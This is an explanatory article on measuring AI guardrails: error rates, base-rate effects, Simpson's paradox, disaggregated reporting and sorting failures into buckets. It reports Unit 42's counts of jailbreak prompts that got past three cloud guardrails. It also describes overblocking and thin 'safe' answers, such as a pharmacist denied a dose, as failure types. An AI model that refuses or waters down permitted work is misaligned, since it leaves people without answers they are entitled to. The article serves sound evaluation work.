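# Failure bucketing in safety evaluations: finding the detector or category behind a blended pass rate

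## What a guardrail evaluation counts

Companies that offer AI models to the public usually add a guardrail, a filter outside the model that checks requests or responses and can block, change or reroute them. A guardrail normally combines several detectors, each of which looks for one kind of problem, such as personal data, dangerous biology or prompt injection (text that tries to override the model's instructions). Testers run a set of prompts through the whole system and often report a single number, the pass rate, which is the share of test cases where the system did what the test expected. Failure bucketing sorts the failed cases by type of error, by the detector that caused the failure and by category of input, and gives a count and a rate for each group.

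What counts as a failure depends on several choices, and a bare percentage hides them.

### The path of a request

When a bank runs a chat assistant behind Amazon's guardrail product, each customer message goes to all the configured detectors in parallel to save time, according to AWS's documentation page *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. If any detector intervenes, the customer gets a preset message and the system discards the call to the model. If none does, the model writes a response and the detectors check that too. If they find a violation, the system either sends the preset message instead or masks the sensitive part, for example by replacing a name with a tag. Otherwise, the response goes out unchanged. A detector's stage is the point at which it runs, either on the input or on the output.

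When a guardrail masks part of a response, such as a phone number, the tester has to decide whether to count the response as blocked or allowed. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also describes a detect mode, in which the guardrail records what it finds but takes no action. AWS recommends this mode for evaluation.

Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, and the guardrail doesn't cause those refusals. In *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sent 123 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get prohibited content out of a model) to three cloud platforms that all ran the same model, with the input detectors switched off. The model refused 109 of them. On Platform 3, the output detectors stopped 8 of the remaining 14, and 6 harmful responses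 reached the user. The result could be reported as 95% of attacks stopped by the whole system (117 of 123) or as 57% of harmful responses stopped by the output detectors (8 of 14), but only the second figure measures the guardrail.

Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, has safety classifiers (trained detector models) around it. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, point out that developers receive the same status, "refusal", whether a classifier blocks or the model itself refuses. A separate field names the classifier's policy area. But according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, that field stays empty when a refusal fits no named category, so an empty field does not prove that the model itself refused.

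A block also doesn't always end the exchange. Developers can set up a fallback, which sends requests flagged by Fable 5's classifiers to a less capable model to answer. The evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a refusal when the tester has configured no fallback or when every fallback model also declines. The same classifiers will therefore appear to refuse less often in a run with fallback on.

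A flag does not always lead to a block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a lightweight first check screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one for the final judgment. The United Nations University says the first check flags about 5.5% of exchanges, while Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the whole system. Counting first-stage flags as blocks would therefore overstate refusals about a hundredfold.

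### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Testers label each case in advance as acceptable or prohibited, and the guardrail then allows or blocks it. If a user asks for the history of the War on Drugs, allowing the request is correct (a true negative, TN) and blocking it is an error (a false positive, FP, or overblocking). If a user asks for working malware, blocking the request is correct (a true positive, TP) and allowing it is an error (a false negative, FN, or underblocking). "Positive" means only that the guardrail flagged the case.

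Here is an invented test with 200 prompts:

| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable prompts | 96 (TN) | 4 (FP) | 100 |
| Prohibited prompts | 20 (FN) | 80 (TP) | 100 |

All the usual rates come from these four numbers.

| Rate | What it measures | Formula | In this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of acceptable prompts that the guardrail blocked | FP / (FP + TN) | 4 / 100 = 4% |
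| False negative rate | Share of prohibited prompts that it allowed | FN / (FN + TP) | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| Recall | Share of prohibited prompts that it blocked | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Precision | Share of blocked prompts that were in fact prohibited | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 84 = 95.2% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 87.0% |
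| Pass rate | Share of all prompts that it handled rightly | (TP + TN) / all cases | 176 / 200 = 88% |

F1 combines precision and recall because either one alone is easy to inflate. A detector that flagged only one blatant prompt out of the hundred prohibited ones would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 1%, but its F1 would be about 2%. *Detector Quality Metrics*, from the documentation of garak, a tool that scans AI models for weaknesses, gives this reason for ranking garak's detectors by F1. F1 ignores true negatives, however, so a detector that blocked all 200 prompts in the table would still score 67%. In garak's figures, "pass" means that the model's response is free of the fault in question, whether or not the detector flagged it.

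The four outcomes must add up to the number of cases, so a reader can check a study's figures by adding them. Unit 42's figures for the input detectors add up to 123 prompts on two platforms (112 blocked and 11 missed on one, 114 blocked and 9 missed on the other). On Platform 1, the study reports 65 blocked and 51 missed, which makes only 116. The other seven prompts have no reported outcome, so the miss rate for that platform could be anywhere from 41% to 47%, depending on how many of them were missed.

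"Wrongly" in these definitions means contrary to the tester's label, so an error can be deliberate. Anthropic says it drew the boundary of Fable 5's biology classifier with a safety margin, which blocks some content that is very likely benign. In an evaluation, those blocks are false positives even though the company chose to accept them.

### When prohibited content is rare

Half the prompts in the invented test are prohibited. Real traffic may look nothing like that. Keep the guardrail exactly as it is, with its 4% false positive rate and 80% recall, and send it 100,000 requests of which 100 are prohibited:

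| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable requests | 95,904 | 3,996 | 99,900 |
| Prohibited requests | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Recall is still 80% and the false positive rate is still 4%, but precision has dropped from 95.2% to 2.0% because the guardrail now makes 3,996 wrong blocks alongside 80 right ones. Four per cent of a very large group is many more cases than 80% of a tiny one. If *p* is the prohibited share of traffic, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, precision equals *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is small enough, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so precision is low.

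The pass rate moves the other way, rising from 88% to 96%, because it weights each group by its share of the cases. A guardrail that blocked nothing would score 99.9% on this traffic.

Published benchmarks tend to contain a high share of unsafe prompts, which makes a guardrail's flags look more reliable. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrail models on a set in which 57% of the prompts are unsafe. One of the best, PolyGuard-8B, wrongly flagged 9.11% of the safe prompts and missed 9.58% of the unsafe ones, so about 93% of the prompts it flagged would be unsafe. If only one prompt in a thousand were unsafe and the error rates held, that share would fall to about 1%. A benchmark's precision or F1 score is therefore a poor guide to how many blocks would be correct in deployment, unless the benchmark's mix of safe and unsafe prompts resembles the real traffic.

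Even large and careful measurements can be reported with an unclear denominator. Anthropic gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries" over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), gives 0.05% as the rate "on production traffic". A refusal rate on harmless queries is a false positive rate, but a rate on all traffic also includes correct refusals. If one request in a thousand were prohibited, catching half of those would produce a 0.05% refusal rate even if the system refused no harmless queries.

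A system may also give no verdict on some cases. When *BioFirewall* (2026) tested AI models on screening biological sequences for hazards, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. An evaluator can exclude such refusals or count each one as a hazard call, and the true positive rate (another name for recall) differs by an order of magnitude between these conventions. Neither is obviously right. Excluding the refusals removes far more toxins than harmless sequences from the test, while counting them as hazard calls credits the model with screening it may never have done.

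### Prompts, responses, sessions, users

The invented tables count prompts. An evaluation can also count responses, whole sessions or users, and the choice changes the same guardrail's result. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, PolyGuard-8B's F1 was 91.17% on prompts, 84.15% on final responses and 82.57% on the reasoning traces that some models write before they answer. *GuardSet-X* (2025), another guardrail benchmark, found guardrail models more reliable on conversations than on single requests.

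Rates per session are the easiest to misread. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. Suppose exactly 5 of 100 sessions contain a trigger, and each session has 20 requests. If each of those five sessions contains only one trigger, the safeguards flagged 5 of 2,000 requests, or 0.25%. If they flagged every request in those five sessions, they flagged 100 of 2,000, or 5%. The session rate is 5% in both cases and in every case between them, so Anthropic's figure does not mean that the safeguards block one request in twenty. It also can't be compared with the 0.05% per query for Sonnet 4.5, because both the system and the unit are different.

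Fallback widens the gap because, once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic's system can send later requests to the fallback model for about an hour without trying Fable 5 first. A user who asks one flagged question and then eleven more may get all twelve answers from the weaker model, even though the classifiers declined only one request.

The same is true of counts by user. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's estimate that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages to its chatbot and among about 0.07% of its weekly users. The user figure is seven times the message figure because a single such message is enough for a user to be counted, even if that user also sent many ordinary ones.

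### From counts to buckets

A bucket is a group of cases that share a failure type, a detector or an input category. A tester can sort the 24 failures from the invented test in any of these three ways.

Sorting the failures by type separates the 4 wrong blocks from the 20 wrong passes. A wrong block occurs when, for example, someone asks how to kill a frozen program on a laptop and gets a warning about violence, and a wrong pass occurs when someone asks for a convincing fake bank email and gets an answer. This distinction comes first because the obvious remedies conflict, since loosening the guardrail to reduce wrong blocks also lets more harmful requests through.

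Sorting by detector asks which component made the decision. If a shop's assistant keeps blocking customers who paste in a parcel number, the fault may lie entirely with the personal-data detector, which takes ten digits in a row for a phone number. Retuning the violence filter would do nothing for them. (Two detectors can also flag the same message, which complicates the accounting.)

Sorting by input category groups cases by what the user asked about or how they asked it. A homework helper, for example, might handle history questions well but block a good share of chemistry questions. Real systems can have similar gaps even within one subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one set of classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, whose questions are much harder.

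Some guardrails now do part of the sorting. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that returns a policy category and a confidence score with each verdict, so a team can audit false positives and false negatives by policy area. The category is useful, but it is also a prediction and can be wrong when the verdict is right. PolyGuard-8B has an F1 of 91.17% for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, but it scored only 16.63% when Wu and colleagues tested it on naming the kind of risk. The best model on that task scored 62.25%. A tester who wants buckets by topic should therefore label the topics before the test and keep the guardrail's category as a record of what it reported.

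## Why one pass rate cannot locate an error

Suppose a homework assistant has a guardrail that handles 2.95% of requests wrongly, and its developers want to know what to repair. They can't work that out from the total. The argument has three premises:

1. The total error rate is a weighted average, in which each category's error rate counts in proportion to the category's share of the traffic.
2. Many different sets of category rates give the same weighted average.
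3. Those different sets call for different repairs.

It follows that a developer who knows only the total doesn't know which repair to make.

The weighted average is plain arithmetic. If category *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of the requests, and the guardrail errs on a share *e*ᵢ of that category, the total error rate is

*E* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ

and the pass rate is 1 − *E*. The formula works for topics, languages or groups of users, as long as each request belongs to exactly one category.

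Say that 95% of the assistant's traffic is everyday questions and 5% is chemistry. Here are three guardrails with the same total:

| Pattern of errors | Everyday questions (95%) | Chemistry (5%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated in chemistry | 1% | 40% | 2.95% |
| Even | 2.95% | 2.95% | 2.95% |
| Almost none in chemistry | 3.1% | 0.1% | 2.95% |

If the errors are concentrated in chemistry, the developers should look at whatever screens chemistry questions, but if chemistry has an error rate of 0.1%, that work would be wasted.

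If most of the errors are harmless requests that were blocked, the developers could probably reduce the total by loosening the whole guardrail, without knowing where the errors occur. But that would also let more harmful requests through in categories where nothing needed fixing.

The total error rate always lies between the lowest and highest category rates, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains, so a total of 2.95% means that at least one category does that badly or worse. The total also limits each category's rate, because a category can't contain more errors than the whole system makes. The highest possible rate for category *i* is *E* / *w*ᵢ, the total error rate divided by the category's share of traffic. That is 3.1% for everyday questions but 59% for chemistry, and a category with less than 2.95% of the traffic could fail every time. A good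 total is therefore decent evidence about most of the traffic but almost no evidence about small categories, which usually include dangerous biology and similar topics.

Systems with nearly equal overall scores often differ more within individual categories. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of language models with similar overall accuracy on English questions. The median gap was 1.24 percentage points in overall accuracy and 4.70 points by subject. These questions tested ability, not guardrails, but averaging can hide differences in guardrail pass rates in the same way.

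### Rate and contribution

A category's contribution to the total error rate is its own error rate multiplied by its share of the traffic. When the errors are concentrated in chemistry, chemistry has a 40% error rate and 5% of the traffic, so it contributes 2 of the 2.95 percentage points, or 68% of all errors. Everyday questions have an error rate of only 1% but contribute the other 0.95 points because they make up 95% of the traffic.

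A category's error rate is how often people who ask that kind of question get an error, and its contribution is how much the total error rate would fall if those errors disappeared. Both are high for chemistry, so the developers can start there, but in other categories one is often high while the other is low. Suppose one request in a thousand is in Welsh and the guardrail mishandles 60% of those. Welsh then contributes only 0.06 percentage points, so a team that ranks categories by contribution may never get to it, even though people who write in Welsh can't rely on the assistant.

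A category's raw failure count, like its contribution to the overall failure rate, depends on how many prompts it has as well as how often they fail. A bar chart of failures by category can have one tall bar simply because the test contained many prompts of that kind, so a reader also needs the number of prompts in each category to interpret it.

### How the total can rise while every category improves

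The developers release a new version. Its error rate is 0.8% on everyday questions, down from 1%, and 35% on chemistry, down from 40%. But exams are approaching, so chemistry grows from 5% to 10% of the traffic. The total error rate is now 90% × 0.8% + 10% × 35% = 4.22%, which is more than 40% higher than before, even though the guardrail has improved on both kinds of question.

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. It is named after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951, although Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule had pointed it out about half a century earlier. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early Covid-19 data showed that a larger share of known cases were fatal in Italy than in China, even though the share was larger in China within every age group.

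The developers can separate the effect of their repairs from the effect of the change in traffic. With the old traffic mix, the new version's total would be 2.51%, so the repairs lowered the total by 0.44 points and the extra chemistry questions raised it by 1.71. The split depends on the order of the calculation. If they change the traffic first and the guardrail second, the traffic raises the total by 1.95 points and the repairs lower it by 0.68. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) proposes a general method for dividing up such differences. It tests the method on a well-known set of university admissions data, where women's overall admission rate was 14.17 points lower than men's, and breaks that gap down by department.

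A reversal can't happen if the mix of categories stays the same, or if every category rate in the new version is lower than every category rate in the old one. The second condition is much stronger than improvement within each category. In simulations, the chance of a reversal in randomly generated data was 3% or less, according to the Encyclopedia. But random data may be a poor model of chatbot use, because the topics people ask about change with school terms and the news.

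Testers can rule out a reversal by running the same prompts through both versions, but the total can still hide a loss. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute made it more biased about others. The combined results showed no such harm, but the results for ambiguous contexts showed significant deterioration on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

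### Three cloud guardrails

Unit 42's comparison of three cloud platforms shows how much a ranking can depend on the mix of cases. The team ran the 123 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 benign prompts through each platform. The benign prompts came from four datasets covering photography, short encyclopedia-style questions, mathematics and Python code. The team added some harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about the software term "kill switch", but did not report separate results for them.

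Unit 42 switched on every safety filter at its strictest setting and left out filters that check facts or relevance. It finished testing before 10 March 2025, so the platforms may behave differently now. Even at the time, a customer with more relaxed settings might have seen fewer wrong blocks.

The first two rows of this table are Unit 42's counts for the input filters. The pass rates follow from them by arithmetic.

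| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts wrongly blocked (of 1,000) | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Jailbreak prompts blocked (of 123) | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Pass rate over all 1,123 prompts | 94.7% | 98.5% | 87.5% |
| Pass rate with benign and jailbreak prompts weighted equally | 76.4% | 95.2% | 89.8% |

Over all prompts, Platform 1 beats Platform 3 by about seven points. It reaches 94.7% while letting through nearly half the attacks, because benign prompts make up 89% of the test and it gets almost all of those right. If benign and jailbreak prompts count equally, Platform 3 beats Platform 1 by more than thirteen points. Nothing about either guardrail has changed. (If Platform 1's filter also blocked the seven jailbreak prompts with no reported outcome, its two pass rates would be 95.4% and 79.2%, and the order would stay the same.)

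Each of the three platforms comes first under some weighting. Platform 2 leads when benign prompts carry between about 11.5% and 98.7% of the weight. Platform 1 leads above that range, and real traffic could plausibly be that benign. Platform 3 leads below it, but it beats Platform 2 on attacks by only two prompts, which is too few to mean much. A company that publishes only a pass rate has chosen one of these rankings, perhaps unintentionally.

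Unit 42 also sorted the wrong blocks by type of prompt:

| Type of benign prompt | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Code review | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Encyclopedia-style questions | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Image requests | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All types | 1 | 6 | 131 |

Mathematics accounts for 73% of Platform 3's wrong blocks and code review for 19%. These shares don't establish that Platform 3's filter is worst at mathematics, because Unit 42 doesn't state how many prompts of each type it used. If there were 250 of each, Platform 3 blocked 38% of the mathematics prompts and 10% of the code reviews. If there were 700 mathematics prompts and 50 code reviews, it blocked 14% and 50%, and the filter is worse at code review. Given the totals, the rate for mathematics could be anywhere from about 10% to 100%.

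Comparisons between platforms are safer, since all three received the same prompts. Platforms 1 and 2 let through every mathematics prompt, including the 95 that Platform 3 blocked. The fault therefore lies with Platform 3's guardrail, or at least with its strictest setting, rather than with the prompts. Code review is the only category in which all three platforms made mistakes. Unit 42 suggests that code-related keywords or formats may set off the filters, which is a reasonable guess, but the team didn't test it. The team also didn't identify which filter blocked the mathematics prompts, so Platform 3's engineers would know which topic to investigate but would still have to find the detector.

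A total can also hide differences between output filters. In the run without input filters, the model left 14 jailbreak prompts unrefused, and the output filters caught 9 of them on Platform 1, 13 on Platform 2 and 8 on Platform 3. The platforms therefore stopped 96%, 99% and 95% of all 123 prompts, although their output filters caught only 64%, 93% and 57% of the 14 that reached them. The gap between Platforms 2 and 3 is 36 points on those 14 prompts but 4 points overall, because the total includes the 109 prompts that the model refused on all three platforms. Fourteen cases are too few for a firm ranking, but a reader who saw only the totals wouldn't know there was a gap to investigate.

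The output filters made hardly any mistakes on benign prompts. Unit 42 first lists two wrong blocks on Platform 2, then writes that no output block was clearly wrong. It also gives the 131 wrong blocks as both 13.1% and 14.0%. These inconsistencies are small, but they are a reason to use the counts rather than the percentages.

Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells AI security products and advertises them in the study, so it has a commercial interest in finding that built-in guardrails fall short. The platforms are anonymous, which makes it hard for others to check the results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, an international group of AI evaluation bodies, asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and any interest in the outcome. Unit 42's interest is at least easy to see, and it matters most for judging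 how good these guardrails are. The change of ranking under different weights would be just as instructive if the counts were somewhat off.

### Origins in fairness research

Reporting results separately for defined groups is called disaggregated evaluation. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) use the term for groups of people, such as those based on race and gender. To show how overall accuracy can hide one group's errors, they describe a test of 100 cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B is 90% accurate.

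People broke down results by category before there was a term for it. The US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results broken down by race, gender and age. Face-recognition researchers have broken down their results since the early 2000s by race, gender and age, and by conditions such as pose and lighting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had tested commercial face-recognition systems for decades, published a breakdown by race, sex, age and country of birth in 2019.

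The best-known example is a test of three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, built a set of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted the errors by gender and skin type. These are the error rates:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
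| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the photographs and, according to *Gender Shades*, between 61% and 72% of the errors. This group had both the highest error rate and the largest share of the errors.

The table also shows that a category's rate is itself a blended rate. Microsoft's program had an error rate of 10.7% on women overall, but 1.7% on lighter-skinned women and 20.8% on darker-skinned women. An evaluator who sorted by gender alone could have mistaken this for a moderate problem affecting all women. The same can happen with a guardrail category such as "chemistry", which may include both easy homework and graduate-level questions, and testers have no rule for when to stop dividing categories.

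The study had practical effects. Barocas and colleagues cite follow-up work which found that the companies had acted on the disparities.

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) extends the argument from groups of people to any feature of a task that might affect performance. One of its examples is an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had caught. The researchers couldn't easily explain why. A hospital that saw only the overall result might replace its radiologists, but the breakdown supports using them alongside the AI. Burnell and colleagues also ask evaluators to publish the result for every test case, so that others can sort the cases in ways the original team didn't think of. They cite an analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI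 conferences fully report their results.

The main question in fairness research is who bears the errors. Failure bucketing takes its method from this research and is also used to find which part of the system causes the errors, so that part can be repaired.

### Micro and macro averages

Evaluators have two standard ways to combine several categories into one number. A micro average pools all the cases, so large categories count for more. A macro average is the mean of the category rates, so each category counts the same. When the homework assistant's errors are concentrated in chemistry, its micro-averaged error rate is 2.95% and its macro-averaged rate is (1% + 40%) / 2 = 20.5%. In the Unit 42 comparison, the pass rate over all prompts is a micro average, and the equally weighted pass rate is a macro average of two categories.

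The macro average is useful when an evaluator doesn't want to overlook a small category, but it depends on how the evaluator draws the categories. Suppose the developers divide everyday questions into 19 topics of equal size, each with an error rate of 1%. There are now 20 categories, and the macro average is (19 × 1% + 40%) / 20 = 2.95%. Relabelling the prompts has lowered the figure from 20.5% to 2.95%, even though the guardrail and the traffic haven't changed.

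Weighting every task equally is also a choice, and it can be hard to justify. Burnell and colleagues give the example of BIG-bench, a benchmark of more than 200 tasks for language models, where a simple average gives understanding sports the same influence as reasoning about cause and effect. A micro average has a comparable problem if the test set doesn't resemble the traffic. Unit 42 used the 1,000 benign and 123 malicious prompts it happened to collect, so a micro average over them isn't representative of any particular platform's users.

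### The case for a single number

People keep publishing totals for good reasons. Burnell and colleagues criticize totals but accept that they show performance at a glance and make systems easy to compare. A customer choosing between three guardrails with forty category rates each has to turn 120 numbers into one choice. A company deciding whether to release a new version also has to reach a single yes-or-no decision. A pass mark that everyone agreed on before the test is also harder to explain away afterwards than a table of mixed results.

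Totals are also more precise than category scores because they draw on more cases. The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. If the test is split into five categories of 20 questions, a category with 17 correct answers has an interval from 64% to 95%. With samples that small, a difference between categories may be due to chance alone.

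Finally, a total leaves less room for selective reporting. Using Unit 42's results, the owner of Platform 3 could truthfully advertise the highest block rate of the three, and the owner of Platform 1 could truthfully advertise one false alarm in a thousand. Either would find it harder to mislead buyers if both had to publish a total calculated with the same weights, and neither had picked those weights. A company that can pick its own weights can choose ones that produce a flattering total as easily as it can choose a flattering category.

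Some evaluators do not report a total score. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), which presents a community-built benchmark, reports a mean for each ability and rejects a composite score as "neither meaningful nor informative" for such varied tasks. This is defensible for research but less helpful to someone choosing a model, who will combine the scores anyway, probably by intuition.

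It is better to keep the total, declare its weights and print the worst category beside it. Undeclared weights can be surprising. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models and vote for the better one. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, and the models' ranking varied by type of prompt. A school that picks a model from the overall ranking therefore relies partly on programmers' preferences. Jung and colleagues also built a tool that lets users set the weights and watch the ranking change. They tried it with only ten practitioners, so there is little evidence yet on whether it helps people choose better.

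Declared weights also avoid Simpson's paradox. If the developers of the homework assistant keep weighting by the old traffic mix, the total falls from 2.95% to 2.51%, which correctly reflects the improvement. They should also publish the 4.22%, since that is the share of requests that actually went wrong.

Unlike the overall error rate, the worst category's error rate sets an upper limit for every category. If the worst category has an error rate of 4%, no other category is above 4%, however small its share of the traffic. This limit applies only to the categories the evaluator defined, and each category needs a minimum number of cases. Otherwise, the "worst" category will often be a tiny group with a high error rate due to chance.

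Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a different companion for the total. They argue that a full list of category scores doesn't allow straightforward comparison, and they condense the list into a measure called Harmony, which runs from 0 to 1. Each category gets a weight that grows with its size and shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the average:

*p*ᵢ ∝ *w*ᵢ exp(−((*a*ᵢ − *μ*) / *b*)²)

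Here *a*ᵢ is the accuracy in category *i*, *μ* is the overall accuracy and *b* sets how quickly the weight shrinks. Harmony is the entropy of these weights (a measure of how evenly they are spread) divided by its maximum. Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed it for 19 benchmarks and 36 models. When they removed overly similar questions, total scores shifted substantially on low-Harmony benchmarks, such as the medical test PubMedQA, but stayed comparatively stable on high-Harmony ones.

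A low Harmony score would be hard to interpret for guardrails, because Harmony penalises unequal category sizes as well as unequal accuracy, and guardrail traffic is nearly always lopsided. The homework assistant with errors concentrated in chemistry scores about 0.08, but the one with an identical error rate in both categories still scores only about 0.29, because 95% of the traffic falls into one category. A low score also wouldn't show which category is at fault, whereas the worst-category figure does.

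NIST's ARIA programme, which evaluates AI in realistic use, arranges its results in a tree, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Evaluators can read the tree as one high-level score or follow it down to specific behaviours. A guardrail report can show both levels in a few lines. For the new version of the homework assistant, it would give an error rate of 4.22% with current traffic and 2.51% with the old traffic mix, and list chemistry as the worst category, with a tenth of the traffic and an error rate of 35%.

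## Sorting failures by type

The homework assistant's developers know that chemistry has an error rate of 35%, but they still have to find out what caused the errors. The guardrail may have blocked harmless questions in some cases, and the test itself may be wrong in others. The practice of sorting failures into buckets comes from software engineers, who have long had the same problem with crashes.

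### Crash reports

When a program crashes on a Windows computer, Windows Error Reporting can send Microsoft a report. The service started in 1999 and ran on about a billion computers ten years later, so programmers could not read the reports one by one. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes how the service sorts them into buckets, which are collections of reports that probably stem from the same bug. The user's computer sends a short label, built mainly from the program's name, the module (a part of the program) that failed and the position within that module. Reports with the same label go into the same bucket, and Microsoft's servers re-sort them with about 500 further rules as more data arrives.

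Programmers usually start with the fullest buckets because a few bugs cause most of the crashes. In a test version of Word, a quarter of all reports fell into 0.06% of the buckets. One driver software company dealt with its 20 most reported problems in 30 days. Within five months, its share of all crashes in the kernel (the core of Windows) fell from 7.6% to 3.8%.

Ideally, each bucket would hold all the reports of exactly one bug, but Glerum and colleagues know of no method that achieves this. Sometimes the reports of a single bug end up in many buckets, which Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2020), a post on the company's jargon, calls "bucket spray". It happens when the label includes something that keeps changing, such as a timestamp. A bug might then cause tens of thousands of crashes a day without alerting a programmer, because each bucket would hold only one report. The opposite fault is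 a "bucket bug", where unrelated failures share a bucket. For example, if a program passes every unexpected error to the same function, the service may attribute all of them to that function.

Glerum and colleagues estimated how common splitting and merging were. In the test version of Office 2010, splitting affected at most 18% of reports for Outlook and 37% for PowerPoint. These are upper limits because they count every bucket with a single report as a mistake. Merging seems to have been rarer. When Microsoft improved its sorting rules, between 0.01% and 3.66% of each month's kernel crashes moved to a different bucket, although this misses any merged bugs that the new rules also failed to separate. The later journal version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large* gives 14% for 2008, but that is roughly the sum of the twelve monthly percentages, so it is probably not an annual rate.

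Buckets in safety evaluations can be too broad or too narrow. A bucket called "refused" can combine harmless questions that the guardrail blocked with prohibited questions that the tester mislabelled as harmless. Separate buckets for bleach, ammonia and chlorine can make a single fault in a chemistry filter look like three minor ones.

Microsoft also describes "failure shift", which happens when a change to the system alters a bucket's label. The old bucket stops filling and a new one grows, so an existing bug looks as if it was fixed and a different bug appeared. A safety team can make the same mistake if it redefines "overblocking" between two versions of a guardrail and doesn't re-sort the old failures under the new definition.

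Some crashes aren't the software's fault. In one Windows test, nearly 5% of the reports came from computers whose owners had set the processor to run faster than its rated speed. Safety evaluations are more prone to this problem because, while a crash is hard to dispute, a safety failure depends on a tester's or grading program's judgment of what the system should have done, and that judgment can be wrong.

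### Seven types of failure

Most failures a tester will find fall into one of seven types. In this table, "grader" means the person or program that judges a response after the test has run.

| Type | What happened | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable verdict | The guardrail gave no answer that the software could read as "allow" or "block" | The guardrail's output format or the software that reads it |
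| Wrong reference label | The tester had labelled an acceptable case as prohibited, or the reverse | The test set |
| Grader error | The grader misjudged the response | The grader |
| Intended block | The guardrail blocked a request as the policy directs, but the user considers this an error | The policy, if anything |
| Overblocking | The guardrail blocked content that the policy allows | The guardrail |
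| Underblocking | The guardrail let through content that the policy prohibits | The guardrail |
| Degraded answer | The user got an answer to an acceptable request, but a much less useful one than the model could have given | The guardrail or the model's training |

Some failures fit more than one row. If testers check the rows from top to bottom and stop at the first that fits, each failure gets one type and the counts add up to the total number of failures. Strands Agents' *Failure Detection*, the documentation of a tool that sorts the failures of AI agents, instead describes a list of more than 20 types, several of which can apply to a single step. Allowing several types keeps more detail, but the counts can add up to more than the number of failed steps.

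The last three types are harder to assign in borderline cases. Suppose a user asks for a birthday poem for her daughter and, in the same message, for a way into her ex-husband's email account, and the guardrail blocks the whole message. If testers label each message by its worst part, the block is correct and doesn't count as overblocking. That rule is sensible for a guardrail that can only block whole messages.

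If someone asks for a computer virus and gets code that doesn't run, that still counts as underblocking. Nobody can do any harm with the code, but the guardrail let through content that the policy prohibits, and the next program might work. A careful tester would also record the severity.

Degraded answers are the easiest failures to miss because nothing is blocked. If a pharmacist asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol and gets only advice to see a doctor, a test for harmful content will record a pass. The answer can include a warning, but it fails if it leaves out the dose the pharmacist needs. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the GPT-5.2 models, reports that on cybersecurity prompts, GPT-5.2 Thinking followed the company's policy considerably more often than earlier models but gave slightly less concrete answers to harmless requests.

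OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models to give "safe completions", which help as far as the policy allows instead of refusing outright, and reports that the models were much more helpful overall. But as outright refusals become rarer, more of the remaining failures are likely to be thin answers, which a count of blocks can't detect.

### Labels and graders

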